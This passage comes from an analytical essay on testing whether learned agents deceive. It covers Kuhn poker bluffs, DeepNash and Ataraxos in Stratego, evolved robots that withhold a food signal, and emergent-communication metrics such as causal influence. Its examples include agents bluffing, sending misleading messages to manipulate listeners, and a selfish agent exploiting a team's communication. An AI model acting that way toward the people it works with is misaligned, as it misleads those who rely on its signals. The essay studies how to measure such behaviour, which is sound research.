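| Queen-holder's belief in the King after a check | 0 | 1/2 |
| Payoff when the opponent has the Jack | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff when the opponent has the Queen | 1/3 | 0 |
| Payoff when the opponent has the King | −3/2 | −7/6 |
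| Payoff over all hands | −1/18 | −1/18 |

The two strategies have the same overall score, although one misleads the opponent and the other only withholds information. Their scores also match when the hands are sorted by the first player's own card, averaging −1 with the Jack, −1/3 with the Queen and 7/6 with the King. They differ when the hands are sorted by the opponent's card, because the bluffing strategy wins a third of a unit more against Queens and a third of a unit less against Kings. This shows only that the two strategies play differently. To know that one of them misleads, an experimenter has to work out what the opponent believed.

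With a strategy between these two, the first player can mislead in both directions. At *a* = 1/6, the first player bets the King half the time. A bet still raises the Queen-holder's belief in the King from 1/2 to 3/4, but a check now lowers it to 3/8, so checking the King also moves the belief away from the truth.

The effect of a bluff also depends on the opponent's card. An opponent with the King knows that the first player has the Jack or the Queen. Since this player never bets the Queen, a bet reveals the Jack. The same bet misleads an opponent with the Queen, so averaging over both cases would blur the two effects.

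### A bluff the opponent expects

The Queen-holder believes a bet has a 3/4 probability of coming from the King, and this is correct over all the bets it faces. It is also better informed against the bluffing strategy than against the checking strategy, which never bluffs. On average, it gives the first player's actual card a probability of 3/4 under the bluffing strategy and 1/2 under the checking strategy.

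Most definitions from signalling theory still count the single bluff as deceptive. It is deceptive under Fallis and Lewis's definition because it makes the Queen-holder's belief less accurate, raising its Brier error from 0.5 to 1.125. Skyrms's definition applies too, because a Queen-holder who knew the card would have won one unit but only breaks even on average against the bluff. The bluff also meets Godfrey-Smith's test, because if the first player bluffed any more often, the Queen-holder would do better to call every time. In Sobel's terms, the bet is both deceptive and a bluff, since nobody would bet the Jack against a Queen-holder who could see it. McWhirter's definition does not count the bluff as deceptive if every first player bluffs at the same rate.

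The objection that an expected signal can't mislead arises here too. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, whom Sobel quotes, define deception as causing and exploiting false beliefs, and consider such beliefs "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior information and the players' actual strategies, and the Queen-holder's estimate of 3/4 conflicts with neither. Sobel replies that in zero-sum games of this kind, equilibria in which players randomise are typically deceptive. The Queen-holder is right about the first player's strategy but can still be misled about the card, which decides who wins the money.

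Sobel's definition also has a drawback, because it counts the checking strategy as deceptive. That strategy contains no bets, but its equilibrium still depends on what the Queen-holder would believe after a bet. Loriente and Diez calculate that the Queen-holder would have to give the King a probability of 3/4. A first player who checks the King could therefore have given the Queen-holder a more accurate belief by betting, which makes the check deceptive by Sobel's definition even though the Queen-holder's belief never moved from 1/2. Only a comparison with the starting belief separates the two strategies.

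### What the bluff earns

Betting the Jack against a Queen loses two units one time in three and wins one unit otherwise, for an average of zero, while checking loses one unit. The bluff therefore gains one unit on average over checking, and a counterfactual listener test that replaced the bet with a check would show this gain. Against a King, the bluff loses two units and a check loses only one. The first player doesn't know which card the opponent holds, and the two effects cancel, so at equilibrium bluffing with the Jack earns exactly as much as checking it.

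Bluffing with the Jack helps the first player in the hands where it has the King. If it always bet the King and never the Jack, an opponent who noticed would stop calling with the Queen, and by the payoff formula the first player could then guarantee itself no better than −1/9, twice its normal loss. The bluffs keep the opponent calling with the Queen often enough to make bets with the King worthwhile. The first player can also reach the optimal score without misleading anyone, by never betting at all, so it needs to bluff only if it bets its Kings.

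Three-card poker complicates the test of retraining an agent to see whether a behaviour depends on the listener's response. The bluff does depend on the response, because the first player should never bluff if the Queen-holder calls more than one time in three and should bluff with every Jack if it calls less often. But the optimal second player calls with the Queen exactly one time in three, which gives the first player the same score at any bluffing rate. A learner that trains against a frozen copy of that player therefore has no reason to settle on a particular rate.

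Loriente and Diez start from the bluffing strategy and let the first player bet the Jack and call with the Queen slightly too often, both by the same amount σ. They show that this loses nothing against the usual second player, but that a second player who adapts by always calling with the Queen and never bluffing with the Jack wins an extra σ/2 per hand. Retraining would therefore need an opponent that keeps learning, or several opponents with different calling rates.

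### A solution without beliefs

Kuhn found these frequencies without calculating what either player believed. He counted 27 complete plans for the first player and 64 for the second, then removed those that another plan always matched or beat. That left a table with eight rows and four columns, in which each entry was the sum of the payoffs over the six possible deals. He then solved the table for the mixtures of plans that neither player could improve on, and these mixtures included bluffs.

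He also changed the size of the bet, which alters the payoffs but nothing about the players' psychology. If the bet is half the ante, the first player always bets the King and bluffs with one Jack in five. If the bet is twice the ante, neither player bluffs.

Loriente and Diez criticize Kuhn, and many later attempts to solve such games by computer, for leaving out beliefs. They added beliefs, checked 243 combinations of behaviour for consistency between beliefs and actions, and kept three. Those three contain exactly Kuhn's strategies, with the same value. The beliefs help explain the solution but aren't needed to find it. An equilibrium solver can therefore produce a bet that misleads an opponent without storing any variable for what the opponent thinks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to find an intention to mislead inside the solver, but not for functional definitions of deception.

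### DeepNash's three bluffs

Stratego has far more hidden information than three-card poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's Flag. Players see where the opposing pieces stand but not what they are. When one piece attacks another, both players learn the types of the two pieces, and the weaker one leaves the board. The Spy, the weakest piece that can move, can capture the highest piece, the 10, but only if the Spy attacks.

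Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned the game entirely by self-play. Its training method aims to stop self-play from cycling. On its own turns, the program's reward *r* becomes

$$r - \eta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid o)}{\pi_{\text{reg}}(a \mid o)}$$

where π is its current policy, *o* is what it observes, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment penalises an action *a* that the program now chooses more often than an older policy, π_reg, did. On the opponent's turns the sign is reversed. Training runs until the policy roughly settles. The settled policy then becomes the new π_reg, and the process repeats. In small games, these steps provably lead to a Nash equilibrium.

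DeepNash does not search ahead, and it has no explicit model of what its opponent holds or believes. Its input does include a record of which types each player's pieces could still be, given the public history of the game, so the network has some of the information needed to work out what an opponent could know. But its reward depends only on the result of the game and the adjustment above.

In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website. Perolat and colleagues picked three situations from games on the site to illustrate bluffing:

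- **Positive bluff.** DeepNash chased an 8 with an unidentified Scout, which is only a 2, as though the Scout were the 10. The opponent led it to the Spy, attacked, and lost the Spy.
- **Negative bluff.** DeepNash moved its unidentified 10, and the opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently expecting a weaker piece. The opponent lost the 8.
- **Scout as Spy.** DeepNash brought an unidentified Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could easily pass for the Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash used a 7 to capture a 5 that might otherwise have exposed the Scout.

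They explain that words like "deception" and "bluffing" describe the play as a human observer might naturally interpret it. This caution is justified, because the opponents' beliefs in these examples are only guessed from their moves, and nobody replayed the positions with a different move to see how the opponents would have responded.

Perolat and colleagues also don't report how often each type of piece behaves in these ways, whereas the poker bluff was easy to analyse because its frequencies were known. An unidentified piece might, for example, be either the 10 or one of eight Scouts, all equally likely. If the 10 always chases an 8 and a Scout does so one time in eight, a chase lowers the probability that the piece is a Scout from 8/9 to 1/2. A Scout that chases then misleads even an opponent who knows these rates. But if Scouts chase just as often as the 10, the chase carries no information,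 and an opponent who takes it as a sign of the 10 has misjudged the player.

The negative bluff is the weakest of the three examples. DeepNash moved a strong piece, and the human opponent suspected a trick. The opponent may have made this mistake entirely because of what they expected of human players. That mistake can't have reinforced the move, because DeepNash never trained against people. If training favoured any of these moves for misleading an opponent, that opponent was a version of DeepNash, so testing for this requires measuring what such a version would infer from the moves.

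### A stronger player, and still no count of bluffs

That measurement may no longer be possible for DeepNash. DeepMind told the developers of a newer Stratego program, Ataraxos, that DeepNash's code no longer works. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, also note that DeepNash's opponents on Gravon were far from the top human level and didn't know they were playing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met.

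Ataraxos is much stronger. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and Ataraxos did not adapt to him. In Barrage Stratego, a version with eight pieces a side that rewards bluffing more, Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the world's top four players.

Sokota and colleagues base their account of Ataraxos's bluffing on players' impressions, without counting bluffs or measuring what opponents believed. Ataraxos uses some bluffs more sparingly than people do, but it also uses others that people consider too risky. Its pieces are hard to identify from the way they move, and its starting arrangements are less predictable than people's. For example, it surrounds its Flag with Bombs only about two thirds of the time, so an opponent can't count on finding the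 Flag that way. Players also felt that it got its opponents to make moves that suited it.

Being hard to read is a form of concealment, but in Ataraxos it may have a cause unrelated to its opponents. Training penalized Ataraxos for deviating from a policy that picks a piece at random and then a legal move at random. Random moves reveal little about a player's pieces beyond what the rules rule out. Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty as training went on, and found that reducing it too fast made the play less varied and often easy to exploit. Ataraxos may therefore be hard to read partly because of the lingering effect of the penalty and partly because predictable play loses. Measuring how well an observer can identify the pieces after training runs with different penalties could help separate the two causes.

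Ataraxos also comes closer than DeepNash to having a listener model. Its network takes as input the probability that each of its own pieces is of each type, given what the opponent can see and assuming that all arrangements and moves had been random. During a game, it also searches by sampling possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces, trying candidate moves, and having its own network play both sides for up to 40 moves. This compares how a copy of Ataraxos would respond to different moves, although the copy's beliefs never appear as numbers. Because the search tests bluffs only against that copy, a bluff that looks good in it may not work against Niemeijer.

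Ataraxos samples the hidden pieces using a separate belief network, which learned from self-play games to predict an opponent's pieces from what a player can see. Sokota and colleagues tested the search with this network and with a substitute that assumed random play. The program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, was 2218 with the belief network and 2148 with the substitute. The uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, but the difference suggests that the way pieces move carries some information about what they are, which a bluff could distort.

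The same network could be used to test for bluffs, since Ataraxos's own pieces are hidden from its opponent. An experimenter could give the network the opponent's view before a suspected bluff, after it, and after an alternative move, and compare the probabilities it assigns to the piece's true type. These probabilities would reflect the beliefs of an opponent who has learned Ataraxos's habits, like the player with the Queen who knows how often a player with the Jack bets. A human opponent might well believe something else. The code for the Stratego experiments and the records of the 20 games against Niemeijer are public.

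## Robots that stopped giving away the location of food

Ataraxos's pieces may be hard to identify for reasons that have little to do with its opponents. Researchers in Lausanne found a clearer case of concealment in simulated robots that competed for food. They could repeat the whole process with robots that couldn't detect one another's signals, to check whether the concealment depended on other robots detecting them.

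### The arena and the robots

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, placed ten robots at random in a square arena with three-metre sides. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath and detecting it with its floor sensors. Each trial lasted 1,200 time steps, or one minute. A robot gained a point for every step at the food and lost one for every step at the poison. Only eight robots could fit around the food at once, and they sometimes pushed each other away.

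Each robot had two tracks, a camera that saw in all directions, and a ring that could light up blue. Its controller was a neural network with 11 inputs connected directly to three outputs. Eight inputs carried the amounts of red and blue light in each quarter of the camera's view. Two more indicated whether food or poison was under the robot, and the last was a constant. Two outputs set the speeds of the tracks, and the third switched the blue light on or off, with no penalty for flashing.

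The robot's genes were the network's 33 connection weights, which started out random. Each population had 1,000 robots in 100 groups. After ten trials, the researchers ranked all the robots by their individual scores and kept the best 200. They recombined and mutated the genes of these 200 to produce the next 1,000 robots, which they assigned randomly to new groups. They did this for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

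The experiment used artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning. A robot's weights never changed during its life, so it learned nothing from its rewards. A high score only improved its chance of having descendants. The comparison with reinforcement learning still holds because payoff alone determined which behaviour survived. The score had no term for what other robots saw or where they went, so selection could act on flashing only through its effect on time spent at the food and the poison. Evolution does differ in a way that matters for the results, because it produces a population of varied controllers, whereas reinforcement learning often produces a single policy.

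### How random light became a cue

In a first experiment, Mitri and colleagues made every robot flash at random, with its light on half the time wherever it was. The light still came to indicate where the food was, because the robots were evolving to find the food and stay there, and a robot that flashes at the same rate everywhere gives off most of its light where it spends most of its time. The paper under the food covered about 2% of the floor. If robots spent half their time on it, half of all flashes would come from that 2%.

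After the second generation, blue light was always more intense near the food than elsewhere in the arena. After the ninth, robots were significantly attracted to blue light. The light was a cue but not yet a signal, because the robots could not control it and selection could not have shaped it to inform anyone.

To measure how much the light gave away, the researchers ranked the four quarters of each robot's view by the amount of blue light in them, at every step until the robot reached the food. They then calculated the share of steps, $p_q$, in which the food lay in the quarter ranked $q$. The information in the light is

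$$I = \frac{\ln 4 + \sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q \ln p_q}{\ln 4}$$

This measure is 0 if the food is equally often in each quarter and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same brightness rank. A robot would score 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

### How the robots went dark

In the main experiment, the network controlled the light, so flashing could evolve along with movement. For the first three generations, the robots flashed about half the time in every part of the arena. As later generations gathered at the food, the light carried more information about the food's location, reaching a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. Robots that approached blue light found the food sooner, so attraction to the light spread.

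Because of that attraction, a robot that flashed while feeding drew in rivals and could lose its place. Robots that stayed dark at the food therefore tended to score higher and leave more descendants. The rate of flashing fell throughout the arena, but it fell most near the food. After generation 52, robots were much less likely to flash there than near the poison. The information in the light had already dropped sharply between generations 16 and 46. Flashing used no energy, so the robots can't have gone dark to save it.

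The robots never stopped flashing completely, and even after 500 generations they were still slightly attracted to the light. Mitri and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. As the light carried less information, approaching it helped less, and attraction declined from generation 36 to generation 200. With fewer robots approaching, flashing at the food became less of a disadvantage. Selection against flashing therefore weakened as flashing became rarer, until it was only strong enough to offset the mutations that kept producing new flashers. In *Robots Reveal Insights into Evolution* (2009), a news article about the study, Mitri notes that evolution does not necessarily lead to optimal solutions.

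The evidence for this loop is fairly weak. The researchers measured selection pressure by how strongly flashing at the food was associated with a low score. This pressure tended to be higher when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation between pressure and attraction averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 populations.

They also tested the role of mutation directly by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination a hundredfold after generation 250. Flashing near the food fell from 12% of the time to 8%, as the explanation predicts. But the information in the light did not fall significantly, because the robots foraged better with fewer mutations, and the larger crowd at the food made up for the lower rate of flashing.

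### A population of different habits

By the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed at the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time.

Responses to the light varied just as much. The researchers placed each robot near a stationary robot with its light on and checked after ten steps whether it had moved closer or farther away. They repeated this 100 times and scored each robot by subtracting its share of retreats from its share of approaches. The average score was 0.05, but 36.1% of robots scored more than twice the average, and 32.6% scored below zero, which means the light repelled them.

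Discover's *To Win the Evolutionary Race, Robots Learn to Deceive* attributed some robots' repulsion from the light to the fact that any robot that flashes must be far from food. The results in Mitri's doctoral thesis on these experiments, *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies* (2009), do not support that explanation. Robots with a slight attraction to the light (0.09) performed best, but average performance was not significantly worse anywhere between −0.29 and 0.37, a range that includes 97.7% of robots. Most repelled robots therefore gained no measurable advantage, and weak selection is enough to explain why they persisted. Some may not have been repelled at all, since a robot that ignored the light could score slightly below zero by chance.

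### Was competition the cause?

If competition caused the robots to stop flashing, they should keep flashing when they have less reason to compete. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, had already tested this in nearly the same set-up. They compared groups of ten clones with groups of ten unrelated robots, and selection of the best individuals with selection of the best groups. The food had room for eight robots in every case, but clones had less reason to compete for a place because they shared the same genes, and robots under group selection had less reason to compete because their scores counted only towards the group's total.

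Under group selection, cloned robots in 12 of the 20 populations evolved to flash at the food and approach blue light. In the other eight they flashed at the poison, and in seven of those they avoided blue light. Both arrangements helped the group find food. Compared with populations whose lights the researchers had disabled, the ability to flash lowered group performance by 4.7% among unrelated robots under individual selection and raised it by 7% to 17% in the other three treatments.

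A later control is even closer to the test of retraining a sender against a listener that never responds. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, evolved robots that could flash but could not see blue light, so flashing had no effect on anyone's score. Among unrelated robots, the light was a significantly more reliable guide to the food when the robots were blind to it than when they could see it. Going dark therefore depended on other robots being able to respond to the light. The light also became more reliable as the researchers increased relatedness in five steps from unrelated robots to clones.

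### Silence and the headlines

Yong (2009) reported the result under the headline *Robots evolve to deceive one another*. Mitri and colleagues called it information suppression, and Mitri's thesis states that the robots "did not evolve to deceive each other". But Floreano and colleagues had already described flashing far from the food as a deceptive strategy in a 2007 article. Mitri's thesis reuses much of that article's text but drops the word "deceptive" from its account of this result. The review *After 150 years of watching* cites the 2007 experiment as a sign that functionally deceptive behaviour can emerge at low levels of complexity.

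In the published experiment, every group consisted entirely of clones or entirely of unrelated robots, so clans never met outsiders. MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) nevertheless described clans that blinked their lights far from the food to draw outsiders away.

"Suppression" is the better word for what a dark robot does at the food. The other robots responded to blue light, robots gained by withholding it, and the blind populations show that going dark depended on that response. But nothing misled the listeners. A robot's network receives only the amounts of red and blue light in its view, so a dark robot looks much like empty floor, except that it may block some of the food's red glow. A listener that sees no blue light there has roughly the same information as if the other robot were absent. The feeding robot benefits by concealing information that the listener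 could have used.

Attributing beliefs to robots this simple requires care, because their networks have no hidden layer and no memory beyond a fading trace of the floor sensor readings. We can still ask which way a flash makes them drive, or what an observer who knew the robots' habits would conclude from the flash.

### Flashing in the wrong place

Robots that flashed away from the food are harder to classify. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six robots are at the food and one is at the poison, and that each robot flashes on 12% of steps at the food and 40% of steps at the poison. On average, there are 0.72 flashes per step at the food and 0.4 at the poison. An observer that knows these figures, but not which red lamp marks the food, sees a flash beside one lamp. Its probability that this lamp marks the food rises from 0.5 to 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.4), or about 0.64. If the flash came from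 the robot at the poison, it misled the observer.

The flash misleads other robots only because the crowd at the food still emits more light in total. If each robot there flashed less than about 7% of the time, blue light would indicate poison, and robots would do better to avoid the light.

A misleading flash could be an accident left over from the random flashing of the first generations. To count as learned misdirection, it must first send other robots the wrong way. An experimenter could test this by replaying a trial with that one light off and checking whether the others reach the food sooner. The flasher must also score higher with its light on. That is far from certain, because luring a rival away helps every robot competing for a place at the food, and the flasher isn't there yet. Finally, selection must have favoured the flash because it misleads rivals to the flasher's benefit.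 If so, robots should flash more away from the food in populations that can see the light than in blind ones.

The published results don't settle the matter. Flashing away from the food declined from its starting rate of one half, which one would not expect if luring raised a robot's score much. It may have declined less than flashing at the food simply because it lowered the score less. Mitri and colleagues measured selection pressure only on flashing at the food, so they cannot say whether flashing elsewhere raised a robot's score.

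Mitri attributes the 4.7% loss in performance to the 2.3% of robots with the most extreme responses to blue light, which had an average performance of 0.01, compared with 0.29 at the best level of attraction. But so few robots would lower the overall average by only about 2%, less than half of the loss. Misleading flashes could account for some of the rest, as could losses among the other robots that were too small to be statistically significant.

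The measure of information can't separate the two possibilities either, because it ignores whether the light points toward the food or away from it. The information is about 0.08 if the food is in the brightest quarter 40% of the time and in the successively darker quarters 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. It is the same if the order is reversed, so that the light usually points away from the food. The reliability measure in the blind experiment has the same limitation. The seeing robots' light may have been less reliable because they went dark at the food, because they flashed more elsewhere, or both. Comparing how often blind and seeing robots flashed in each part of the arena would help separate these explanations.

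## Messages that agents learn to send, and whether anyone listens

The robots' blue light had no meaning at first and came to indicate food only because of where the robots gathered. Many experiments in multi-agent reinforcement learning give agents a dedicated channel for sending symbols, such as 0, 1, 2 and 3, that have no preset meaning. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024) explains that the agents' networks start with random weights and no list of words, and that the agents have to develop a means of communication by interacting. Researchers call this emergent communication. The messages are usually what game theorists call cheap talk, meaning that sending them doesn't directly affect any agent's reward.

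A log of agents' messages can look deceptive even if no agent was misled. For example, an agent might send a 2 before every left turn, then send a 2 and turn right. This misleads another agent only if that agent takes a 2 as a sign of a left turn, and agents can send informative messages throughout training without any other agent using them.

### Informative messages that nobody used

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two requirements for communication. An agent shows positive signalling if its messages depend statistically on what it observes or does. An agent shows positive listening if the messages it receives change its beliefs or behaviour. Most of the measures then in use detected only signalling, so they could not establish whether any agent was listening, even though an agent would appear to have no reason to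 signal if nobody listened.

To check, they trained pairs of agents on what they call matrix communication games. Each agent chooses an action, and a table that both can see in full gives their payoffs for every combination of choices. Before they act, one agent, picked at random, sends a symbol, and the other replies with one. The tables had two, four or eight actions per agent, and the channels had four, six or ten symbols. The agents' interests partly overlapped.

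When the table stayed the same from round to round, the agents never learned to communicate, because each could simply adapt to what the other usually did. The researchers then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the other player harder to predict. Now the messages seemed to matter. Lowe and colleagues measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message *m* and its own next action *a*:

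$$SC = \sum_{a}\sum_{m} p(a,m)\,\log\frac{p(a,m)}{p(a)\,p(m)}$$

This measure is 0 if the message gives no information about the action, and it can reach 0.69 when there are two equally common actions. It was about 0.2 for the trained agents in the two-action game and 0.001 for agents that sent random symbols. Plots of the policies also showed one agent clearly signalling what it would do next.

Then they trained the agents again, replacing each message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency barely changed, even though no message could now affect the other agent. Two further variations showed why it stayed nearly the same.

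| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Messages scrambled | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message layer left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate network for messages | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

In the normal design, an agent's network had shared layers that fed two output layers, one for actions and one for messages. As the agent learned to choose good actions, the shared layers came to group the games by which action was best. The message layer received input from the same shared layers, so it tended to produce different symbols for different actions even when its weights were random. With a separate network for messages, most of the effect disappeared. The agents' rewards hardly differed between the four conditions, ranging from 1.39 to 1.43 in the two-action game.

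The agents had little reason to listen to messages. When the researchers trained another network to predict a player's action, the network did about as well without that player's message as with it, because the payoff table already contained the information. The same was true for agents that played repeated games and remembered the last five rounds.

Agents still learned to signal when their messages were scrambled from the start of training, which is a clean version of the retraining test. Signalling is therefore weak evidence of listening, and it is even weaker when training directly encourages signalling. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Bachrach, Eccles and colleagues, gave agents built-in biases towards signalling and listening, and these agents performed better.

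### Changing the message and watching the listener

To detect listening, Lowe and colleagues proposed the causal influence of communication, or CIC. The experimenter freezes a situation, gives the listener each possible message in turn, and records how its action probabilities change. For a situation in which the listener observes *o*,

$$\text{CIC}(o) = \sum_m p(m) \sum_a p(a \mid m,o)\,\log\frac{p(a \mid m,o)}{p(a \mid o)}$$

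Here *p(m)* is the probability that the sender sends *m*, and *p(a | o)* is the listener's probability of taking action *a*, averaged over all the messages. The final score is the mean over many situations.

Suppose the runner from the grid game has to send the guard a 0 or a 1 before either of them moves, and sends each half the time. The guard goes west with probability 0.9 after a 0 and 0.3 after a 1, so its average is 0.6. The inner sum for a 0 is

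$$0.9\log\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1\log\frac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226$$

The same sum for a 1 is 0.184, and the CIC is the average of the two sums, 0.205. If the guard ignored the channel, every fraction would be 1, so every logarithm and the CIC would be 0.

In the published values, a message with no effect scores the natural logarithm of the number of symbols rather than zero. For a channel with four symbols, this floor is 1.386. The average in the two-action games was 1.408, only 0.022 higher. The score was within 2% of the floor in 89.3% of those games and in 99.9% of the games with eight actions.

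Simpler tests of listening can fail. One measure, instantaneous coordination, is the correlation between one agent's message and the other's next action across all games. Lowe and colleagues describe a case it would miss, in which a sender always announces its next action truthfully and the listener always plays the best reply. With random payoffs, each reply is best half the time after any given message, so the correlation is zero even though the listener depends on every message. Switching off the channel in trained agents can make useless messages look useful, because a network may do badly just because the input is unfamiliar. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend training from scratch with and without the channel.

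Their formal definition of listening has a similar weakness because it compares the listener's behaviour after a message with its behaviour after a string of zeros. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) offers a stricter version that counts how many other messages would have made the listener act differently.

As calculated here, CIC measures only a message's effect on the listener's next action. A message could raise the probability the guard assigns to the west exit from 0.6 to 0.9 without changing its next action, because it was going west anyway. The CIC would then be 0, although the guard's belief had changed and might affect what it does ten steps later.

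### An agent rewarded for influence

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed nearly the same measure at about the same time, but used it as a reward. Agent *k* earns a bonus for its influence on each other agent *j*:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\Big[\,p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j)\ \Big\|\ \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j)\Big]$$

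The first distribution is what *j* is likely to do, given what it sees and what *k* actually did. The second averages what *j* would be likely to do over the actions *k* might have taken, weighted by how likely *k* was to take them. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are. If messages replace actions in the formula, the runner would earn a bonus of 0.226 for sending a 0 and 0.184 for sending a 1, and its average bonus is the CIC.

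The measure is counterfactual because it is based on what the listener would have done at a particular moment if the sender had acted differently and everything else, including the memory in the listener's network, had stayed the same. If the layout of a map leads both players to go west, their movements correlate, but the runner gets no bonus for that because the guard would have gone west whatever the runner did.

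This calculation requires knowing what the listener would have done. The basic version assumes that the sender moves first, and it gives the sender's training direct access to the listener's network. In a later version, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions and works out its influence from those predictions. This model of the listener covers actions but not beliefs, and if it is wrong, the agent gets a bonus for influence it doesn't have. Jaques and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the bonus only when the other agent was in view, where predictions were more accurate.

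They tested the bonus in two games in which agents collect apples and do better as a group if they cooperate. In one run, an agent trained for influence moved only when it was going after an apple. Its movements became a signal, even though the agents had no communication channel. When it set off, a second agent could infer that there was an apple outside its own view, and changed its plans.

Jaques and colleagues expected agents that influence others through a communication channel to do so honestly. The listener trains only on its own reward and can ignore any message, so it should respond only to messages that help it. Consistent with this, they found that agents influenced more by messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other across 100 experimental settings. They add that honesty may depend on agents meeting repeatedly, because a liar then loses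 its influence, and may not hold in a single meeting.

Their argument applies only on average, and only if the listener keeps learning. A sender's messages can be informative on average even though some of them mislead the listener, as bluffs do in three-card poker. A listener that has stopped learning can't start ignoring the messages, even if they mislead it.

Influence can't distinguish the two cases. Suppose the guard learned its responses from a runner that sent a 0 when the west exit was open and a 1 when the east exit was. The guard then goes to the open exit 80% of the time with a runner that keeps to this code, and 20% of the time with one that swaps the symbols. If each exit is open in half of all episodes, both runners send 0 and 1 equally often, and both have an influence of 0.205.

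The measure remains in use. *PIMAEX* (2025) applies the same counterfactual reasoning to messages between agents that explore together. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) trains one agent to send messages that change what another does, and without this objective the agents needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance. Rewarding influence helps cooperative agents learn to communicate, but an agent with other interests could earn the same bonus by misleading the others.

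### What makes a message false

The runner that swaps the symbols sends false messages only because the guard's training had given the symbols a meaning, and before that training a 0 was neither true nor false. The meaning may hold only for one pair of agents. Cope and Schoots note that agents trained together typically settle on a fixed code that their networks store, so two strangers would share a code only by luck. A stranger's message could easily send the guard to the wrong exit, but the stranger's training would not have favoured the message for having that effect.

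Agents that work well together may still interpret their signals differently. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies a sender and a receiver that occupy separate environments and share only the signal and the reward. It measures how similarly the two interpret signals, separately from whether they coordinate.

A receiver can also choose the wrong action when the messages it gets are true. In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), two senders each transmit half of what the receiver needs to know. A receiver that learned its responses to each half separately, and picks between them at random, chooses the wrong action about half the time. Both messages are accurate, so the errors come from how the receiver combines them.

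*When Less is More* (2025) describes a game in which a sender sees a coin toss, reports it truthfully or not, and is rewarded if the receiver guesses wrong. The sender can win if the receiver believes a lie or disbelieves the truth, so comparing the report with the coin doesn't show whether the sender misled the receiver. A receiver that ignores every report can't be misled by true or false ones.

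### Communication between competitors

Most experiments on emergent communication use agents that share a goal. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) says that meaningful communication may emerge among cooperating agents but not among fully competitive ones. Early results were also discouraging for agents whose interests only partly conflict. In a negotiation game described in another survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), agents rewarded for the players' combined score learned to rely on messages, but selfish agents did not.

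*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) examines games that range between full cooperation and full competition. The sender's target is a point on a circle, and the listener's target lies a fixed angle away from it. Only the sender knows where the targets are. It sends a message, and the listener then picks a point. Each player's loss is the distance in degrees around the circle from that point to its own target. At a fixed angle of 0°, the players' interests are identical. At 180°, their losses always add up to 180°, so one player can gain only at the other's expense. If the listener learns nothing about the targets from the message, both players lose 90° on average.

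"Emergent Communication under Competition" reports that agents communicate more the more their interests overlap, and that standard learning algorithms can produce communication even between agents whose interests partly conflict. In a negotiation game, communication emerged only when both agents stood to benefit from it, which required a small change to the rules.

Noukhovitch and colleagues also point out that influence doesn't distinguish communication from manipulation. The 90° baseline helps, because a listener that loses more than that would have been better off ignoring the messages. But the baseline measures losses, and they did not measure beliefs. Suppose the listener's target is always 60° clockwise of the sender's. The sender's target is at 100°, so the listener wants to reach 160°. If the sender truthfully sends "100", the listener goes to 160°, and the sender loses 60°. If the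 sender sends "40" instead, a trusting listener adds 60° and goes to 100°, the sender's target. The listener is now certain of something false, but it loses only 60°, which is better than the baseline. With targets 120° apart, the same trick would make the listener lose 120°, which is worse than the baseline.

The trick stops working if the sender always uses it and the listener keeps learning. The listener will learn to read "40" as 100°, just as the buyers discount sellers' inflated claims.

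### One selfish agent in a cooperating team

In *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) first trained a team of agents to cooperate on a grid. Each agent saw only its surroundings, turned what it saw into a list of numbers, and sent the list to nearby agents, which could pass information on. The researchers then replaced one agent with a self-interested one that had reason to abuse the team's established way of communicating. They trained only this new agent and left the rest of the team fixed.

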